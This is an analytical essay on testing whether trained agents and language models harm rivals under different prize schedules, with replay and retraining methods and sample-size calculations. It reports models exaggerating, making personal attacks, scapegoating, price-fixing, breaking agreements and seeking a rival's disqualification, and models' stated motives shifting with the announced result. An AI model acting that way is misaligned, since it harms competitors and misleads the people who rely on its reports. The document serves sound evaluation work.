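None of these studies shows whom people harm in a contest that pays equal steps between places. The prediction that they will attack the nearest rival, even if that rival has no chance of winning, therefore comes from mathematics, not observed behaviour. Chowdhury and Gürtler wrote in 2015 that theorists had not yet studied sabotage in contests with several prizes, and that most field evidence came from sport. Huang and colleagues have since developed a theory for three contestants, but they provide no data on whom people choose to harm.

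Staff rankings rarely have equal gaps between the rewards for adjacent places, which limits their use as a source of such data. Under Microsoft's former review system, employees at the top received bonuses and promotions, and those at the bottom often feared for their jobs, but moving up one place in the middle may have been worth little. One engineer said that people openly sabotaged others' work, but we cannot tell from the account whether they chose stars, close competitors or colleagues at risk of dismissal. Drago and Garvey surveyed Australian employees and found that they helped each other less when pay depended on relative performance, but this finding does not show whom they refused to help.

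Grading on a curve has a similar problem. If the top fifth of a class receives an A and the next fifth a B, a student gains by passing a classmate only if doing so raises the student's grade. If students were instead ranked individually and each place gained earned the same reward, passing any classmate would help.

Motor racing is more promising because some of the gaps between its rewards are equal. Formula 1 awards 12 points for fourth place, 10 for fifth, 8 for sixth, and so on down to 2 for ninth. A researcher could check whether drivers in this range obstruct the nearest car or the one with the best chance of winning. However, a driver can usually obstruct only a car that is close on the track, and blocking it also protects the driver's own position, so the nearest car would be the usual target under almost any prize schedule.

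A laboratory contest would avoid that difficulty. Experimenters could give three people unequal starting scores, let each take a point from either opponent at the same cost, and compare prizes of 1, 0 and 0 with prizes of 1, 1/2 and 0. With starting scores like those in the election example, the player in third place should attack the leader under the first set of prizes and the runner-up under the second.

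## Testing trained agents for harm to rivals

An auditor can run experiments on trained agents that nobody could run on candidates for mayor. The auditor can save a contest partway through, weaken one rival, replay the rest hundreds of times, and then retrain the agent with a different reward. The test has five steps:

1. Read the prize schedule from the code, including bonuses for kills and any shaping terms, which are small rewards given during play to speed up learning.
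2. From saved states, handicap or remove one rival, replay the contest many times, and measure the change in the agent's reward.
3. Count how often the agent actually harms each rival, and what this costs its own score.
4. Retrain the agent in the same environment with absolute-score, winner-take-all and linear placement rewards, with a bystander rival present.
5. Compare which rivals the agents harm under each reward.

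Steps 1 and 2 measure the incentive to harm rivals, and the other three measure whether agents act on it.

### Reading the prizes from the code

The auditor should work out the actual prize for each finishing place by adding up everything a player receives during a contest. Reward names in the code can be misleading. For example, hisss, the Battlesnake package, includes a reward called "KILL", which sounds like a bonus for the snake that makes the kill, but the code never checks which snake that was. In a game of four, each death gives every survivor 1/3, and the snake that dies loses an amount that depends on how many are left.

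| Finishing place | From rivals' deaths | From its own death | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4th | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 3rd | 1/3 | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| 2nd | 2/3 | −1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1st | 1 | | 1 |

The total rises by 2/3 from each place to the next, so this is the version of the linear placement reward that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Ties earn half credit. If two snakes die together at the start, each gets −2/3, halfway between the totals for third and fourth place.

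The code has no case for a fifth snake. If five snakes started, the first to die would receive 0 and the second would receive −1, so a snake would do better to die first than to finish fourth.

The totals also assume that training weights every turn equally, but many training methods discount later rewards. Suppose each turn of delay reduces a reward by 1%. At the start of the game, a rival's death on turn 100 is worth 0.122 to a snake that outlives it, while a death on turn 50 is worth 0.202. So the agent gains by hastening the death of a rival it would have outlived anyway, even though the finishing order stays the same.

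Under the package's cooperative reward, each death subtracts 0.25 from every survivor's reward, and subtracts 0.25 from the dead snake's reward for each snake alive on the previous turn. If all four snakes could otherwise survive until a time limit, killing one lowers the killer's reward by 0.25. But if play continues until one snake is left, the penalties add up to 1 for every loser, whatever its place, and 0.75 for the last survivor. Apart from the 0.02 for each turn survived, that is a winner-take-all reward with a prize of 0.25.

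The toolkit by Song and colleagues can automatically check whether a custom reward belongs to one of its reward types, such as the competitive type, in which the players' total reward is fixed. Linear and winner-take-all rewards both pass the check for the competitive type, so the auditor must still measure each prize gap.

### Measuring the value of a harm by replay

For step 2, the auditor saves states from ordinary games and runs two batches of replays from them, one unchanged and one in which a rival loses, say, 5 coins. The auditor makes the change instead of the agent, so the result leaves out anything the agent would lose or any bonus it would earn by attacking. The handicap should be one the agent could inflict itself. If the handicap removes a rival from the game, that rival must stay in the final ranking, below everyone who remained.

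The number of replays depends on how much the reward varies from game to game. If the agent is equally likely to finish in each of four places, its linear reward has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of

[(1/2)² + (1/6)² + (1/6)² + (1/2)²] / 4 = 0.139.

For an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of δ with a two-sided 5% test, the auditor needs

games per condition = 2 × 0.139 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / δ² ≈ 2.18 / δ².

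The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% test and the 80% chance, respectively. Because δ is squared, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many games. In the earlier example with normal noise, taking 5 points from Cal was worth 0.0445 to Ann, which takes about 1,100 games per condition to detect. Taking 5 points from Dee was worth only 0.0134, which takes about 12,000 games per condition.

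Shmakov and colleagues ran a tournament of 25,000 four-player games of Tron among 12 agents, so each agent played about 8,300 games. If half of one agent's games included the harm, the auditor would have about 4,200 games per condition. That would be enough to detect the gain from harming Cal but not from harming Dee.

Because the placement reward is a sum of pairwise comparisons, an auditor can measure the gain from a harm with fewer test runs. If the harm changes only Dee's score, Ann's results against Ben and Cal add noise and no information, so the auditor can ignore them and compare how often Dee finishes ahead of Ann in each condition.

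Reusing the random seeds, the numbers that fix the luck in a simulation, saves even more. With identical luck, the two games in a pair differ only in the victim's score, so Ann's reward either stays the same or rises by exactly 1/3. If *q* is the probability that the order changes, the auditor needs about 7.85 × (1 − *q*)/*q* pairs.

| Victim of a 5-point harm | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|
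| Gain to Ann | 0.0407 | 0.0445 | 0.0134 |
| Games per condition, using Ann's whole reward | 1,300 | 1,100 | 12,000 |
| Games per condition, using only the comparison with the victim | 220 | 200 | 530 |
| Pairs of games with identical luck | 56 | 51 | 190 |

Identical luck is hard to achieve because many simulators draw all their random numbers from one sequence. If Cal makes one fewer draw because of the handicap, every later coin lands in a different place and the two games diverge. Giving each player and the map a separate sequence reduces the problem. Partial matching still helps. If the agent's rewards in paired games have a correlation of 0.5, the auditor needs about 550 pairs to detect the gain from harming Cal.

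All these figures are based on the assumption that the games are independent. If the auditor replays one saved state 1,100 times, the result is precise but applies only to that state. Dee may have no chance left there, even though she had one at the start of the contest. The auditor should use many saved states from different stages and count each state, not each replay, as one observation.

### Counting attacks and their cost

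In step 3, the auditor watches the agent play without interfering, then divides the number of attacks on each rival by the number of opportunities, such as turns when that rival was within range. A raw count would make nearby rivals look like preferred targets under any reward. The auditor should define an attack and an opportunity before looking at the results, and should take the same measurement on an agent that cannot see its rivals to find the rate of accidental damage.

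To find how much of its own score an agent gives up by attacking, the auditor goes back to states where the agent attacked, blocks the attack, and compares the agent's score with and without it. In the normal-noise example, each of Ann's coins is worth about 0.020 to her, so she should give up at most about two coins to take five from Cal. If she loses one coin by attacking, she makes a net gain of 0.024 when she attacks Cal and a net loss of 0.007 when she attacks Dee, so the placement reward would not explain continued attacks on Dee.

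### Why training can miss a small incentive

A learning agent has to detect the same small gain in the same noise, usually from fewer examples of the action. Shmakov and colleagues trained each of their agents for 2.72 million timesteps, or roughly 90,000 games if a game lasts about 30 timesteps. An agent that tried one particular attack in 1% of those games would see its consequences about 900 times. With so many games without the attack for comparison, about 550 attacks are enough to detect the 0.0445 gain from harming Cal, but detecting the 0.0134 gain from harming Dee takes about 6,500.

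If the attack on Cal costs one coin, the net gain falls to 0.024 and the number of attacks needed to find it rises to about 1,900, twice as many as the agent tried. The gain is also harder to find because the placement reward arrives only at the end, so the agent must connect it with an attack it made many moves earlier.

Even an advantage too small to pass a significance test can affect training, because the agent is adjusted a little after every batch of games and these adjustments can add up over a long run. An agent that stays peaceful after a short run may not stay peaceful after one a hundred times longer. A language model can also work out the incentive by reading the scoring rule, without trial and error.

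An agent that gains from attacking Cal may overgeneralize and learn to attack anyone within range, including rivals whose defeat doesn't increase its reward.

### Retraining with two bystanders

A test needs one bystander to distinguish the linear reward from the absolute-score reward, and a second to distinguish both from winner-take-all. Suppose the agent and one competitor collect coins on the same field, and each finishes with between 20 and 80. A strong bystander collects between 60 and 90 on its own island, and a weak bystander collects between 20 and 40 on another. The agent has a device that delays a rival long enough to make it miss 5 coins. Coins that the competitor misses stay on the field, where the agent can pick them up.

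The strong bystander always finishes with at least 55 coins, even after a delay, so the weak bystander can never finish first, but it can still finish ahead of the agent. The next table shows whether the agent gains, before costs, by delaying each rival.

| Reward | Competitor | Strong bystander | Weak bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute score | Yes | No | No |
| Winner-take-all | Yes | Yes | No |
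| Linear placement | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The device should work once per game, against one rival drawn at random. If the agent could choose the rival, it might always pick its best target, and the auditor would learn nothing about the others. The auditor could also add a bystander that is certain to finish last. Only a score-difference reward gives the agent a reason to delay this bystander, so the test would also distinguish that reward from linear placement.

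Everything except what the reward measures should stay the same, including the size of the rewards, because larger rewards affect a learning algorithm more strongly. Dividing coins by a constant can make the absolute-score reward vary about as much as the placement reward.

*Coopetition-Gym v1* (Pant and Yu, 2026) shows that retraining on this pattern is practical. The package contains 20 environments for agents with partly conflicting goals. It keeps the game's payoffs separate from the reward that trains the agent, so a user can switch among three rewards (private, integrated and cooperative) without changing the game. Pant and Yu trained 16 algorithms in every environment under every reward with seven random seeds, for a total of 6,720 runs. The study cost $10,500 in computing, or less than $2 per run. None of the three rewards depends on placement, so the results do not show how ranking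 affects behaviour.

They also found that training broke down for some algorithms under certain rewards but not others. An auditor should check that every agent learned to play competently before comparing how much harm each one does, because the auditor can't learn anything about the reward from an agent that never learned to use the device.

For step 5, each training run counts as one observation, however many games the finished agent plays. Suppose every agent trained on linear placement delays the weak bystander more often than every agent trained on absolute score. Counting both directions, a split that clean would arise by chance 10% of the time with three runs per reward, 3% with four, and 0.06% with seven. This test therefore needs at least four runs per reward to give a convincing result.

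### How the test can mislead

The most likely error is to mistake an own-score effect for a comparison effect. If the agent earns more after the auditor removes the competitor, part of the gain may come from the coins the competitor left behind. The auditor can separate the two effects with paired replays, one with the harm and one without. The auditor takes the scores from the replay with the harm, replaces the agent's score with its score from the other replay, and works out the agent's place again. The change in reward from that substitution is the own-score effect, and the rest of the gain is the comparison effect.

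An agent may also have learned to attack because the designer rewarded kills during training. To check for such a bonus, the auditor can compare games in which the agent eliminates a rival with games in which the auditor removes the same rival at the same moment. If the finishing order and everything else match but the agent receives more reward for its own kill, the difference is the bonus. Deleting the bonus from the code doesn't change an agent already trained with it, so the auditor has to retrain the agent from scratch without it.

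Opponents that adapt can hide an agent's incentive to harm them. If they learned alongside the agent, they may have learned to keep their distance or strike back, so the agent may rarely attack them. The incentive remains, and attacks may return when the agent meets opponents that don't defend themselves. In replays, a victim that retaliates lowers the measured value of the harm. The auditor should therefore measure the value of harm against fixed opponents first, then repeat the count of attacks against several groups of opponents that the agent has never met.

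Removing a player can also put the agent in a situation that never came up in training. The agent may then play badly, which makes the removal look less valuable than it would be to an agent used to smaller contests. Giving the player a small handicap instead is less likely to cause this problem.

### Language models in a debate with one winner

With language models, an experimenter can change the stated prize schedule by editing the prompt. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4 propose answers to a shared task over several rounds, with each model able to read the others' earlier proposals. In the competitive version of the prompt, they told the models that the game was zero-sum with one winner and that the loser would be removed from the platform. Another language model scored each answer for flattery, incendiary tone,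 exaggerated claims about its own quality, and personal attacks on opponents. The researchers combined these scores into an "over-competition" score. They measured quality by accuracy on the search questions and by factual support on the other two tasks.

| Task | Over-competition, ordinary debate | Over-competition, one winner | Quality, ordinary debate | Quality, one winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
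| Search questions | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |

The prompt clearly changed the models' behaviour, but the experiment does not show whether ranking caused the change. The experiment introduced a single prize and a threat of removal together, and included no version with individual scoring or equal steps between places. The most common behaviour was exaggeration, which is self-promotion rather than harm to a rival. Personal attacks come closer to harm, but they were less common than exaggeration and incendiary tone.

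In one variant, the models also voted on which proposal was worst. The models that did well in the voting were broadly those that rank highly on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the votes mainly reflected the quality of the answers. An agent that cared only about the single prize should usually vote against its strongest rival, but these models may have voted on quality simply because they were told to pick the worst proposal. Ma and colleagues did find that models scapegoated more in later rounds, giving opponents bad reviews to protect themselves.

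Ma and colleagues also ran the debate with ten models, adding six to the original four. The over-competition scores were lower on all three tasks, at 0.11, 0.89 and 0.92. This would be expected if a larger field discourages harm, but some of the new models were also more restrained than the original four. Ma and colleagues do not regard the change as significant.

Adding a neutral judge that commented on the answers after each round reduced the score for persuasive essays from 1.18 to 0.71, but it also cut accuracy on the search questions from 0.20 to 0.10.

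### Language models running rival businesses

Vending-Bench Arena, described in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives language models more ways to hurt each other. Each model runs its own vending machine at the same location as its rivals. The models can trade and cooperate, but Andon Labs scores each one individually. In the single-player version, Andon Labs tells the model in the prompt that only its final bank balance counts. Andon Labs publishes a ranking, but the reward is an absolute score, so the Arena does not test a placement reward.

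Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the models' average balances from six single-player games each and four Arena games among the three.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three agents earned less with competitors next door, so each could expect to earn more if a rival did badly. In an earlier round, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its rivals not to sell drinks below $2.15 and then cut its own price to $2.14. Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and it matched the lower price the next day. Sol then complained to the simulated management and asked it to intervene, fine Opus or disqualify it. The management never intervened in any dispute. Over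 the whole round, Opus broke 11 agreements with competitors, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

Asking for a rival's disqualification is an attempt to harm it, but doesn't require concern for rank, since Sol could have sold more drinks with Opus gone. The price agreements also suggest that the models were pursuing money. If all the players keep to a high price, they can all earn more, but their linear placement rewards still add up to the same total.

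Neither the debates nor the vending games isolate harm to bystanders. The University of Tokyo mahjong comparison retrained agents under different placement rewards, but it reported the agents' finishing places, not which rivals they took points from.

A modified Arena could supply the missing test. It would add one machine in another city, with its own customers and suppliers, and let the models file complaints against that machine's owner. In some games, the models would be told that only their own balance counts, and in others that each place gained in the final ranking adds the same amount to their reward. If models filed a false complaint against the distant owner in 10% of games under the first wording and 50% under the second, about 20 games per wording would usually be enough to detect the difference. A single-player year costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $476 with Opus 5.5, so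 the tested model alone would cost roughly $2,100 or $9,500 per wording. Measuring a gain of 0.0445 in the tested model's reward with 1,100 games would cost at least $114,000 per condition.

### Incentive, behaviour and disposition

An agent has an incentive to harm a rival if, given the reward and the contest, it would gain by doing so. Its behaviour is what it does, and its disposition is what it would tend to do across many situations, including those where the incentive is absent. None of the three guarantees another. For example, Andon Labs scores Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 each on its own balance, but the two models treated price-fixing differently. In each of its six Arena games, Opus 5 either suggested fixing prices with its rivals or agreed to do so. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding roughly thirty times and decided against it each time.

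If an agent harms rivals under a placement reward but not under an absolute-score reward, the harm is probably a means to a better place. It does not show that the agent values harm in itself. To look for a disposition to harm rivals, an auditor can put the trained agent in positions where harm earns nothing. Shmakov and colleagues describe such positions in tic-tac-toe for three or more players, where a player who can no longer win can sometimes decide which opponent does, but gains nothing from the choice under a winner-take-all reward.

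If the agent keeps attacking in such positions, it may only be repeating a habit that increased its reward elsewhere. Showing that it values harm would take stronger evidence, such as the agent giving up reward to hurt rivals in many unfamiliar games where no similar attack had ever increased its reward.

A language model's stated motives are not enough to show why it competed as it did. After each debate, Ma and colleagues interviewed every model twice, telling it once that it had won and once that it had lost, and asked why it had competed too hard. o3 blamed itself in 61% of cases and the rules in 7% when told it had won, but itself in 14% and the rules in 86% when told it had lost. Claude Opus 4 shifted the other way, blaming itself in 49% of cases when told it had won and 98% when told it had lost. The debate records were the same in both interviews, so at least some of these answers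 depended on the announced result and not on the model's motives during the debate.
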